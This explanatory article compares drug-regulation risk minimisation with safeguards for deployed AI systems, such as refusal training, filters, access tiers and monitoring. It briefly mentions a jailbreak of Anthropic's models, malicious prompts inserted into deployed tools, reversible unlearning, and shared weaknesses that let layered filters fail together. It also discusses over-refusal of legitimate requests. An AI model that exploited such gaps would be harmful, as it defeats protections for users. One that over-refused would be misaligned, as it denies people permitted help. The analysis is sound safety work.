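# Risk minimisation measures for deployed AI systems: how they are chosen, specified and evaluated

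## What risk minimisation measures are and where the idea comes from

A risk minimisation measure is an action meant to prevent a known harm from a released product, or to make that harm rarer or less serious. The term comes from drug regulation, where measures range from the leaflet in the box to a rule that only accredited hospitals may give the medicine. Companies that release artificial intelligence (AI) systems take the same kind of action, usually under other names, such as safeguards or mitigations.

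OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, is one system with risk minimisation measures. OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that more than 900 million people use it each week. Some of them write to it about suicide, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) put their number at more than a million a week, an estimate based on OpenAI's own data. One identified risk is that ChatGPT gives one of these users a method of suicide. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes several of OpenAI's measures against this risk, which include training the model to refuse requests for instructions and showing users a local crisis line. Since May 2026, the Trusted Contact feature has also let adult users name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert if a conversation suggests serious danger.

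These measures depend on different people. The refusal needs nothing from the user, while the crisis line helps only if the user calls it. Trusted Contact requires five steps. The user must find the setting and name someone, that person must accept within a week, OpenAI's software must detect the danger, a trained reviewer must agree with the software, and the contact must read a short alert without any chat details and get in touch. If, for illustration, each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the feature would work in about a third of cases. The first step is a real concern, as Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that a person in crisis might not manage the setup.

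### Message, tool and intended outcome

Drug regulators have worked on this problem in detail for over a decade. The European Medicines Agency, which oversees medicines in the European Union, put its first guidance on risk minimisation into effect in March 2014. The third revision of its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI* (2024) has applied since 6 August 2024. Pharmacovigilance is the work of detecting, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of medicines, mostly after they reach the market.

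The Agency defines a risk minimisation measure as an intervention intended to prevent adverse reactions to a medicine or reduce their occurrence, or to reduce their severity or impact on the patient if they happen. Because the definition refers to what the intervention is intended to do, a measure that fails still counts as one, and whether it works has to be evaluated separately. Some measures reduce the impact of reactions without reducing their number. For example, if a patient carries a card naming the drug they take, an emergency doctor can read it and treat a reaction sooner.

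The Agency describes every measure as having two components, a message and a tool. The message is the key information about the risk and about what the doctor or patient should do. The tool delivers the message and supports or controls how people act on it. Some messages need no words. A small pack, for example, implies that overdose is a danger, or that the patient should see a doctor before taking more. It also helps control how the medicine is used, since a patient who runs out of tablets has to go back for a new prescription, which gives the doctor a chance to check on the treatment.

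The split is useful mainly when something goes wrong. If doctors keep prescribing a drug to patients who should not have it, the warning letter may never have arrived, in which case the tool failed. Or the doctors may have read the letter and not believed that the drug was dangerous for those patients. Sending another letter would fix the delivery problem but do little to convince doctors who did not believe the first one.

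Routine measures apply, with small exceptions, to every medicine. They comprise the official summary of the product's characteristics for health professionals, the patient leaflet, the labelling, the pack size and the legal status (whether the drug needs a prescription, for instance). The Agency expects these to deal with most risks. Additional measures are for the risks that remain too large, and the Agency divides them into two groups:

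- Educational tools inform and remind. They include guides, checklists for prescribers, forms that structure a conversation about the risk, patient cards and patient diaries.
- Control tools put a condition in the way. A doctor may need a special qualification, a clinic may need accreditation, or a pharmacist may have to see proof of a medical test before handing over the drug.

Control tools are for rare cases, such as drugs that can damage an unborn child. The Agency has since covered those drugs in a separate document, *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI Addendum I* (2025). Control tools burden patients and clinics, and the Agency weighs that burden against the risk when it chooses between tools.

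Risk minimisation measures are meant to produce outcomes at three levels. First, the measure has to reach the people it is for. Second, those people have to learn something, form an attitude to it and act as intended. Third, patients should have fewer or milder adverse reactions. Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. For example, every prescriber in a country can receive a letter without changing what they prescribe. The third level is the hardest to assess, because clinical guidelines and medical practice change at the same time and affect the same outcomes.

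A measure can succeed at all three levels and still cause harm elsewhere, through what are called unintended outcomes. The Agency gives the example of a warning meant for one group of patients that leads doctors to withhold the drug from another group, for whom the benefits outweigh the risks. Patients may also switch to a treatment less safe for them. A familiar AI counterpart is over-refusal, in which a system blocks legitimate requests along with dangerous ones.

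### The same scheme for AI systems

Applying the scheme to AI requires distinguishing the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it in its own work, as a hospital does with software that reads scans. A consumer chatbot may have no deployer, only a provider and users. The table lists the main kinds of measure, the closest drug-safety equivalent of each, and the people each one depends on.

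| Measure | How it reduces the risk | Nearest drug counterpart | Who must act for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Removes dangerous material before the model can learn from it | Formulation of the drug | The provider, before training starts |
| Model training | Teaches the model to refuse or redirect dangerous requests | Formulation of the drug | The provider, again for each new version |
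| Input and output filters | Separate software checks requests and replies and blocks some of them | A pharmacist's check before dispensing | Whoever runs the filter, provider or deployer, and keeps it current |
| Access limits | Restrict who may use the system, how much, or for what | Prescription-only status, pack size | The provider, who enforces the limit; users, who may have to prove age or credentials |
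| Warnings | Tell the user about a risk and what to do about it | Leaflet, warning on the label | The user, who must read the warning, believe it and act |
| Human oversight | A person checks an output or a flagged conversation before anything follows from it | Administration under a qualified professional | A reviewer with the time, knowledge and authority to overrule the system |
| Rollback | Returns users to an earlier version | None that is close | The provider, who must have kept the earlier version in working order |
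| Withdrawal | Takes the system or a function out of use | Recall, or loss of the marketing authorisation | The provider or a regulator; deployers, who must stop using it |

Training-data filtering, model training, and input and output filters are safeguards, meaning measures inside the model or the software around it. They fit the drug scheme least well, because almost all the measures in the Agency's guidance work by informing people or controlling what they do. The guidance mentions changing the product itself only briefly, noting that a drug's form or formulation can help to prevent wrong dosing, misuse or abuse. For AI systems, changes to the product are central, and they often give users no information. For example, a user has no way of noticing what a provider left out of the training data.

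The levels of outcome also change. For a warning, the middle level is still what people know and do. For a safeguard, evaluators need to find out first whether the system behaves differently, and then how users respond, since they may rephrase the request or switch to another product. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut the share of replies falling short of the company's own standards in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in recent traffic. That is a large change in what the model writes, but a count of replies cannot show whether fewer users came to harm, which is a third-level outcome.

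Failure at the first level is easier to spot. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, which the non-profit Common Sense Media hosts, opened more than a dozen new linked accounts and wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. They received no alerts, according to the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* of October 2026, so parents would have had nothing to respond to.

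### Algorithmovigilance

Medicine was also the first field in which researchers systematically applied drug-safety thinking to AI. Peter Embí, a physician and informatics researcher, named the approach algorithmovigilance. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an Algorithmovigilance Movement*, he recalled using the word at a research meeting in Portland, Oregon, when someone raised the unintended consequences of machine learning. He published the term in a 2021 commentary in *JAMA Network Open*, prompted by a study by IBM scientists of ways to remove bias from algorithms that predict postpartum depression.

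His definition, repeated in *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance* (Embí, 2024), covers the scientific methods and activities for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. In the Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021), Embí qualified the comparison with drugs by pointing out that the effects of algorithms also depend on how a hospital deploys them, who interacts with them and where they enter the clinical workflow. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where he now works, has put the idea into practice with a system that combines governance, adverse event reporting, monitoring by teams and a response process.

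Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, turned the analogy into five principles.

Balendran and colleagues first propose evaluation after approval. Trials before a drug's approval generally include no more than about 3,000 people, who tend to be healthier and less varied than the eventual patients. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that a trial of 3,000 people will include no case. The researchers want AI systems to be tested again after approval too, on data from later periods, other institutions and other clinical settings. They also want studies of the people around the system, because an accurate model can still disrupt a clinic.

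The second principle is case reporting. Anyone, including patients, can report a suspected drug reaction, and regulators pool the reports in databases. A report about an AI error would need details that a drug report has no place for: the version of the system, the hardware, the software that prepared the data, and the sequence of events before the error. Automatic logs record some of this, but they usually leave out what was happening in the clinic.

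Third, drug regulators standardise their data with a shared medical dictionary, MedDRA, so that two hospitals describe the same reaction in the same words. Without a similar dictionary for AI, ten reports of one fault can look like ten different faults.

The fourth is causality assessment, which is needed because a report establishes only a suspicion that the drug caused the reaction. A doctor may stop the drug and see whether the reaction goes away, or give it again and see whether the reaction returns. The doctor then grades the link on a scale from certain to unlikely, with further categories for cases that nobody can yet judge. For AI, Balendran and colleagues propose reproducing the error under the same conditions, then removing or changing components one at a time to find the one responsible. Rerunning a stored input is safer than giving a patient the drug again, because it endangers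 nobody. But generative systems can give different answers to the same input, so one rerun without the error proves little, and engineers have to compare error rates over many runs.

The fifth is telling people the results of the first four. A drug's official summary lists its known reactions by frequency, from "very common" (at least one patient in ten) down to "very rare" (fewer than one in 10,000). Balendran and colleagues propose a similar document for each medical AI system, with a plain version for patients and a public database of known adverse events. The document should also state which groups of patients nobody has tested the system on.

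Later writers have broadened the term "algorithmovigilance". In *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a viewpoint article, it also covers complaints, user behaviour and effects on workflow, and the monitoring plan sets out before deployment the criteria for rollback or retirement. Practice seems to lag well behind. Williams and Scurrell (2026) report in *The Watchtower Imperative*, citing work by Dolin and colleagues, that only 9% of the AI-based tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

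### How far the comparison with drugs holds

The comparison with medicine works best for harms that appear only in wide use. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Reports to a US database of vaccine reactions helped to reveal it. The authorities kept the vaccine in use, but issued a warning and adjusted dosage advice for the group most affected, males aged 12 to 17. Monitoring made this narrow response possible; the alternatives were to ignore the problem or deny everyone the vaccine.

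Some AI harms plausibly develop in the same way. Williams and Scurrell consider drug surveillance the closest precedent for monitoring harms that build up over months, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which no test of single replies could detect. OpenAI has called risk that becomes clear only over time a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signals can be scattered across otherwise ordinary conversations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the same medical precedent to argue for adverse event reporting on AI in general.

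A medicine has an authorised use, and doctors know when they depart from it. But Weidinger and colleagues stress that developers often design generative AI systems to be open-ended. This leaves no clear line between intended and unintended use, which makes it harder to decide in advance what to watch for.

A more serious difficulty is that the product keeps changing. A drug sold in March is the same as one sold in September, so evidence about it accumulates. But between September 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI introduced parental controls, the GPT-5 update, Trusted Contact and a separate mode for teenagers. The European Medicines Agency suggests allowing 12 to 24 months before the first evaluation of a risk minimisation measure for a drug. On that timetable, an evaluator would be studying a product that no longer existed. Monitoring is still worthwhile, but every finding needs a version number,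 and someone has to judge whether it still applies to the current version.

Some users also attack the safeguards and adapt to them, which a drug's ordinary side effects cannot do. Drug regulators do know about abuse, and some control tools exist to stop people diverting medicines to illegal use. Williams and Scurrell cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that adversaries had inserted malicious prompts into generative AI tools in live use at more than ninety organisations during 2025. A failure rate measured among ordinary users is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker can get. Openness is also riskier than it is with drugs, because a precise public account of how a filter works may help attackers get round it.

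The most important weakness for evaluation is probably the denominator. A harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure, the amount of use from which harms could arise. Health systems hold records of prescribing and dispensing medicines that researchers outside the manufacturer can often use, whereas only the company can count a consumer chatbot's conversations. Outsiders can collect incidents, and the Stanford AI Index figures that Williams and Scurrell quote rose by 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Harm per conversation fell if use grew faster than that over the same year, but outsiders can't determine whether it did from incident counts alone.

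OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. On the scale used for drug side effects, that frequency counts as "rare", but among 900 million weekly users it comes to roughly 630,000 people. These signs do not establish that the chatbot caused harm. Checking that would take both health records, which OpenAI does not normally see, and the chats, which health services do not see. Hospitals are in a somewhat better position to monitor the AI they use, because they can observe both the tool and the patient. Even there, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), developers and the organisations that adopt their products monitor different aspects of the system, and keeping their data separate may limit what anyone can learn across organisations.

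Some risk minimisation measures are easier to change and test for AI than for medicines. When a drug company revises a patient card, it submits drafts to national authorities in their own languages, and it may need interim arrangements while packs with the old card are still in distribution. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can change a refusal, filter or warning for every user at once, though it cannot do so for copies of a model that people have already downloaded. It can also compare versions with and without a measure before release, as OpenAI did internally with summaries that carry safety-relevant context between conversations. However, a mistaken change can reach users just as quickly. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its mode for teenagers, and found that some protections had become worse.

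## How developers and regulators choose measures

Even a provider that can change a filter for every user in an afternoon has to decide whether a filter is the right measure. For drugs, the European Medicines Agency's guideline on risk minimisation, Module XVI, tells companies and national authorities to consider first whether routine measures, such as the leaflet and the prescription requirement, would be enough. They should add other measures only where the drug's benefits would otherwise no longer outweigh its risks.

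### What drug regulators weigh

For the risks that remain, the Agency's points to consider include how bad the harm is, which regulators split into seriousness and severity. A reaction is serious if it kills or endangers life, puts someone in hospital, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. Severity is how intense the reaction is, so a severe headache is usually not serious, while even a mild stroke is.

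Companies and regulators also work out what doctors and patients would have to do at each step, in the clinic or at home, and whether they would have to do it once or for years. They look at the dose, the length of treatment and how patients take the drug. An injection that patients give themselves, for example, leaves more room for error than one given by a nurse. They also consider who the patients and professionals are, how they are likely to use the drug, and what they need to know when they use it.

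The burden on patients and the health system must be proportionate to the risk. Finally, the Agency considers implementability, which is how likely a measure is to achieve its intended outcomes in practice without causing unintended ones. Evidence on this can come from evaluations of earlier measures, from research during the design of the new one, and from patients and professionals. The Agency doesn't assign weights to these criteria, so two regulators could apply them to the same drug and choose different measures.

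For a chatbot whose users may be suicidal, the listed criteria support more than one measure. The harm is as serious as any, which justifies going beyond routine measures. Refusal training is easy to implement, but it burdens nurses, novelists and researchers who have legitimate questions. Alerting a friend barely affects other users, but is hard to implement because of the setup it needs.

The strictest option for a drug is a control programme, which adds control tools to routine measures and educational material. The European Medicines Agency keeps these programmes for rare situations in which a serious risk could have an especially severe impact and milder measures would not be effective. Its examples are drugs that can harm an unborn child, drugs with a dangerous potential for abuse, and gene and cell therapies that hospitals must be able to trace.

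Control programmes are rare partly because they take so much work. If only qualified doctors may prescribe a drug, someone has to write the training, run it and issue the certificates. A traceability system needs records from the factory, every distributor and the clinic. These steps delay treatment for every patient, including the great majority who would never have had the adverse reaction. Some may go without treatment altogether, which the Agency lists as an unintended outcome of risk minimisation. Suppose a drug would seriously harm 10 of its 100,000 users, and a control programme prevents 9 of those cases but leads 1% of patients, or 1,000 people, to give up treatment. That may be worth it for an acne drug but is probably not for a cancer drug.

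### Safe design before guards, and guards before warnings

Safety engineers also rank the kinds of measure. Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for writers of safety standards, puts inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users third. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that a feature of the product itself is likely to keep working, whereas even a good guard can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow instructions. On a paper shredder, for example, a slot too narrow for a child's fingers is better than a cover that stops the motor when lifted, and the cover is better than a warning sticker.

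The EU's AI Act applies the same order to AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include software for filtering job applications. *Article 9*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the current wording. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. Where they cannot eliminate a risk, they must add mitigation and control measures if appropriate. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training, taking into account the technical knowledge deployers can be expected to have. The residual risk, which remains after these measures, must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

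Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets no figure for "acceptable" risk, although providers must test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they define beforehand. The Commission's original draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which could have meant at any cost. The final phrase, "technically feasible", is looser but does not mention cost either, and providers will probably disagree about what it demands. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, a legal analysis, compares the Commission's draft with the amendments that the Council and the Parliament proposed.

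Article 9 does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from August 2026 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as recruitment or education. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "AI omnibus", moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. Lawmakers cited delays in technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance. Systems already on the market at those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 9 unless it significantly changes the design.

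Some providers will find safe design hard to achieve even when the article applies. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) reports work with a bank on the compliance of a system that reads CVs, scores applicants against the job description and draws up a shortlist for human recruiters. The system runs on another company's general-purpose model, without further training. Its provider is responsible for compliance, but has no say in how the other company trained the model and may not get the technical information needed to assess it. For such a provider, safe design mostly means choosing different components. For instance, older software that matches weighted keywords is easier to inspect, but it can miss an applicant who describes the right experience in other words.

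The omnibus also introduced a test for measures, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The Act now bans AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans other systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such output, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The explanatory part of the law lists data cleaning, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection without ranking them, and providers have to choose mainly by results. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways round them.

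### Whether the order holds for AI

Ziosi and colleagues accept the logic of Guide 51 and arrange their own review in roughly its order, but they argue that, for AI, the measures early in that order are not reliably the strongest or the most durable. If they are right about these changes made at the source, choosing measures by their results suits AI better than choosing them by kind.

Filtering the training data is the measure closest to safe design, since a model is less able to provide information it never learned. But companies have to filter enormous amounts of text in many languages, and their filters make mistakes. Removing text can also lower the quality of the remaining data, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context. Early evidence suggests that filtering can robustly keep knowledge of complex scientific subjects out of a model, but that it works less well on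 simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A provider therefore cannot judge how well filtering will work from its top rank in the order of measures alone.

Changes to a model after its first training raise more doubts about durability. Engineers use "unlearning" methods to remove a capability the model already has. These methods suppress the capability in most situations, but determined users can restore it with the right prompts or some further training. Ziosi and colleagues worry that a company could release a model because it wrongly believes the removal will last.

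The objection doesn't reverse the order, because measures outside the model have their own weaknesses. Monitoring reduces risk only if someone acts on the alert in time. Filters can become outdated as users change their habits, and they can be too strict as well as too lax.

How the provider releases the model probably matters more. People who download a model can run it without the provider's filters, so only changes to the model itself still apply. In that case, Guide 51's preference for design holds, even if the design is imperfect. When the model stays on the provider's servers, users cannot remove a filter, and the provider can strengthen it in days. Guide 51's order is still a sensible way to consider the options, but the provider has to test the measures on the model and risk in question to find out which is strongest.

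### Fixing the criteria first

A provider also needs to know when it has done enough to reduce risk. For the most capable models, the EU sets this out in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, including Ziosi as a vice-chair. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with binding duties in the AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026. The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

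Companies that sign the Code commit to a cycle:

1. **Set acceptance criteria.** For each major risk, the company defines measurable tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It describes in advance which measures each tier would require.
2. **Assess.** The company identifies the risks, tests the model, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the results with its criteria.
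3. **Mitigate.** If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds measures, restricts the release or holds the model back. The measures must stand up to deliberate attack and suit the way the company distributes the model.
4. **Reassess.** The company goes through the assessment again, and proceeds only if the risks are now acceptable.

Signatories complete the full cycle at least before a model goes on the market, and they run lighter tests throughout its life. Their comparison with the criteria must include a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after testing, the tests missed some of its capabilities, or people get around the safeguards. The Code's example measures include data filtering, refusal training, input and output filters, and staged access that starts with vetted users. Like the omnibus, the Code does not rank its measures.

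The cycle has a weakness at the point where companies judge mitigated risk against the criteria. A filter makes a harmful answer less likely to reach the user, but it doesn't change the model's capabilities, so the model stays in the same tier. To conclude that the filter has made the risk acceptable, the company needs to estimate the harm with the filter in place. The Code requires companies to estimate risk, but a word such as "moderate" meets that requirement.

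Ziosi and colleagues similarly criticise current practice. Companies use capability as a stand-in for risk, which leaves out circumstances such as who is likely to attack and how. It also makes measures hard to justify, because nothing ties them to a particular way harm could happen. Some companies treat a threshold as a reason to stop a release, while others treat it as a reason to strengthen their measures. Many don't include a safety margin. Because each company writes its own criteria, companies can also differ in how much risk they consider acceptable.

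### A fixed limit, or as low as practicable

Older industries have tied acceptance criteria more closely to harm. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For a fleet that flies ten million hours a year, that is at most one expected failure per century. The main alternative to a fixed limit is to require that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this rule, an operator must keep reducing risk until the cost of the next improvement is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

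Everyone knows a fixed limit beforehand, so a company that has spent heavily on a product cannot loosen it at the end, and outsiders can compare one product with another. In US aviation the regulator sets the limit, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. However, a fixed limit is only as good as the estimates compared with it. For some AI risks, such as losing control of a system, there is no relevant history on which to base an estimate, and a precise figure could mislead. A limit also has to use the right unit. A service with a billion conversations a day could cause one harm every day and still meet a seemingly strict limit of one harm per billion conversations.

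ALARP needs no precise figure, and it becomes more demanding as better measures appear. This suits AI, where a measure that was impracticable last year may be practicable now. It also gives a company that could easily meet a fixed limit a reason to keep reducing risk. However, the company that would pay for an improvement is usually the one that judges whether it is practicable. On its own, ALARP can also allow a very large risk if reducing it would be expensive enough.

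UK nuclear regulation combines numerical limits with a duty to reduce risk. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these figures, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Article 9 of the EU AI Act similarly requires risk to be reduced as far as technically feasible and the remaining risk to be acceptable, but it sets no numerical limits. The combination seems the best model for AI when someone can estimate the harm. If nobody can, it is probably more honest to rely on ALARP alone, provided that somebody outside the company checks the judgement.

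Many AI companies instead look at marginal risk, the difference in risk between a new model and a baseline, such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in total risk. If each of ten successive models is 5% riskier than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but the tenth is 63% riskier than the model the company started from.

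### What a filter catches when harm is rare

Whichever rule applies, the provider has to work out what a measure would do at full scale, and percentages from a test can mislead. Suppose a filter checks 10 million conversations, 10 of which are harmful. In tests, it caught 95% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would catch nine or ten of the harmful conversations and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

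Suppose a filter screens 10 million conversations, 10 of which are harmful. If it catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will flag 9.5 harmful conversations on average and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in a thousand is therefore correct. Blocking every flagged conversation would stop 9 or 10 harmful ones but deny about 10,000 people a legitimate answer. A provider might accept that to prevent help with a biological weapon, but surely not to prevent rude jokes.

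A second stage changes the figures a great deal. Suppose a slower, more expensive model checks only the conversations the first filter flagged, correctly confirming 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirming 1% of the harmless ones.

| | First filter alone | With a second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 9.5 | 8.55 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 10,000 | about 100 |
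| Share of flags that are correct | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 13 |
| Human review, at three minutes per flag | about 500 hours | about 5 hours |

People can now realistically review every flag, and the expensive model has to run on only about 10,000 conversations instead of 10 million. But the number of missed conversations nearly triples. The provider can catch some of these by making the first filter more sensitive, since the second stage will remove most of the extra false alarms. The 1% may be optimistic, though, because the harmless conversations that the first filter flags are the ones that look most like harmful ones, and the second stage may well flag them too.

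The result also depends heavily on how common the harm is. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, the first filter alone would catch 9,500 harmful conversations and wrongly flag about 9,990 harmless ones, so nearly half of its flags would be correct. A provider that has no idea how often a harm occurs can't tell whether a filter is precise enough, even if it scores well on tests.

### When two layers fail together

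In that example, a conversation stays flagged only if both stages agree. A provider can instead let either of two layers block a request, for example by training the model to refuse and also filtering its replies. This catches more harm but also causes more false alarms.

How much more a second layer catches depends on whether it fails on the same requests as the first. If each layer misses 10% of harmful requests, 100 out of 1,000 get past the first. If the second layer's failures are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of the total get through both. But if the second layer misses half of those 100, 50 get through, or 5% of the total. Multiplying the two layers' measured miss rates would then underestimate the number of harmful requests that get through by a factor of five.

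Evaluators have to test layered safeguards together, because separate tests do not show how many requests get past both layers. If the first layer misses 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, the second could miss 50 of those 100 and another 50 of the remaining 900. Each layer would then have a 10% miss rate when tested separately, and 50 requests would get past both.

Layers are likely to fail together when they share a weakness. Language models tend to be less safe in languages with little training text, so a request in one of those languages may get past both the model's refusal training and a filter that uses a similar model. Attackers increase this risk because they look for requests that pass every layer. The second layer therefore adds most when it uses information that the first does not, such as who the user is.

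### One model, two kinds of access

Anthropic chose a layer of this kind for its most capable public models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anyone can use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

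Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives as the reason that people could misuse the model's abilities in these fields to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. Under Guide 51's order of priority, the first option would be to remove those abilities. But a team defending a hospital's network has to find the same flaws as an attacker, so removing the ability would take it away from defenders too. A filter that reads only the request cannot always tell defenders from attackers, because both may ask the same question. Checking who is asking adds information that the request lacks, but it makes extra work for legitimate users, as does a rule that only qualified doctors may prescribe a certain drug.

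Anthropic reached this arrangement in stages. At first it judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class and gave access to only a handful of organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It released a public version less than three months later. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the company had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model safely and quickly, which meant they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That could still be as many as 500,000 sessions in 10 million, and the number of false alarms among them cannot be determined from the percentage alone.

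When its safeguards triggered, Anthropic gave users an answer from a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of a refusal, which made false alarms less disruptive. The switch would often make little difference to a student with an innocent question about network security. It would matter more to professionals with hard problems, whom the verification programmes are meant to serve.

The first safeguards were soon changed. Someone found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and this prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when the models returned in July, Fable had a new classifier that sorts requests by risk and blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. The figure covers only this known technique, and attackers will presumably try others.

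## How measures are specified and monitored

An outsider with access to Fable could test Anthropic's figure of more than 99%, because it is a rate for one action and one known technique. The statement that a model "has safeguards" can't be tested, because it is true whether the model refuses every dangerous request or only one in a hundred.

Company policies are often precise in some parts and vague in others. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, the company commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The policy clearly assigns this decision to OpenAI's leaders, who accept or reject safeguards recommended by an internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee. But reasonable people could disagree about whether the same test results show that risks are "sufficiently"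 minimized, so the policy needs a number or a test to define the term. For the higher "Critical" level, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the policy was to halt development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. This establishes when to act and what to do first, but not what would be enough to end the halt.

### What a checkable specification contains

A specification is checkable if someone who did not write it could look at the records and decide whether the provider carried out the measure, and whether it worked. That takes about ten items:

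- the risk, meaning who comes to harm and how ("misuse" is too broad, while "the chatbot gives a suicidal user a method" is narrow enough)
- the target population, meaning the people the measure has to reach and those who have to act on it
- the trigger, an observable event that starts the measure
- the action that follows, and how quickly
- the performance floor, which is the worst acceptable result, together with the way of measuring it
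- the owner, a person with the authority to carry out the measure and to stop it
- the indicators, which are the figures the owner will collect
- the review dates, and the events that bring a review forward
- the expected side effects, and a way to count them
- the result that would force a change, and what the change would be

The last item is the easiest to leave out and probably the most useful. If a filter catches 82% of harmful requests, it has met a target of 75% but missed one of 90%. A provider that never wrote down a target can present the same result as a success or a failure.

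Indicators are either process indicators, which show whether people and software carried out the measure as planned, or outcome indicators, which show whether the harm fell. A provider needs both to tell whether a measure failed because it was not delivered properly or because it did not help the people it reached. If harm falls while a measure is not being delivered, for example because a helpline number fails to appear on users' screens, something else caused the improvement.

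### How drug regulators write it down

For a medicine in the EU, most of these items go into the risk management plan, which is part of the marketing authorisation, so the company is legally obliged to carry out the measures in it. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, part V of the plan gives, for each safety concern, the chosen tools, their most important intended outcomes and the reason for choosing each tool. Part III contains the protocols and milestones of the studies that will evaluate these tools. An annex lists the key messages of any additional measures.

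A separate dissemination plan covers delivery in each country. In it the company sets out who will receive which materials, when it will send and resend them, and which other channels it will use, such as medical societies or conferences. Patients on long treatments may need the same material repeatedly. National authorities approve the materials before the company distributes them, and each carries a version number and approval date. The company also keeps records, for example of which clinics received a guide, so that an evaluator can later check whether delivery failed.

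The Agency wants companies to set their indicators of success in advance. They can base a threshold on figures from before the measure was introduced, or on how often the problem occurs in similar groups of patients. Suppose 30% of patients receive a drug without the liver test they need, and the plan sets a maximum of 10%. A study then finds that the measure has cut the share to 14%. This is less than half the original figure but still above the threshold, so the company has to find out why. It might learn from interviews that rural clinics wait weeks for test results, a problem that another letter to doctors would not fix. The Agency also asks whether the people who took part in such a study resemble those who did not, since doctors who ignore guidance may also ignore questionnaires.

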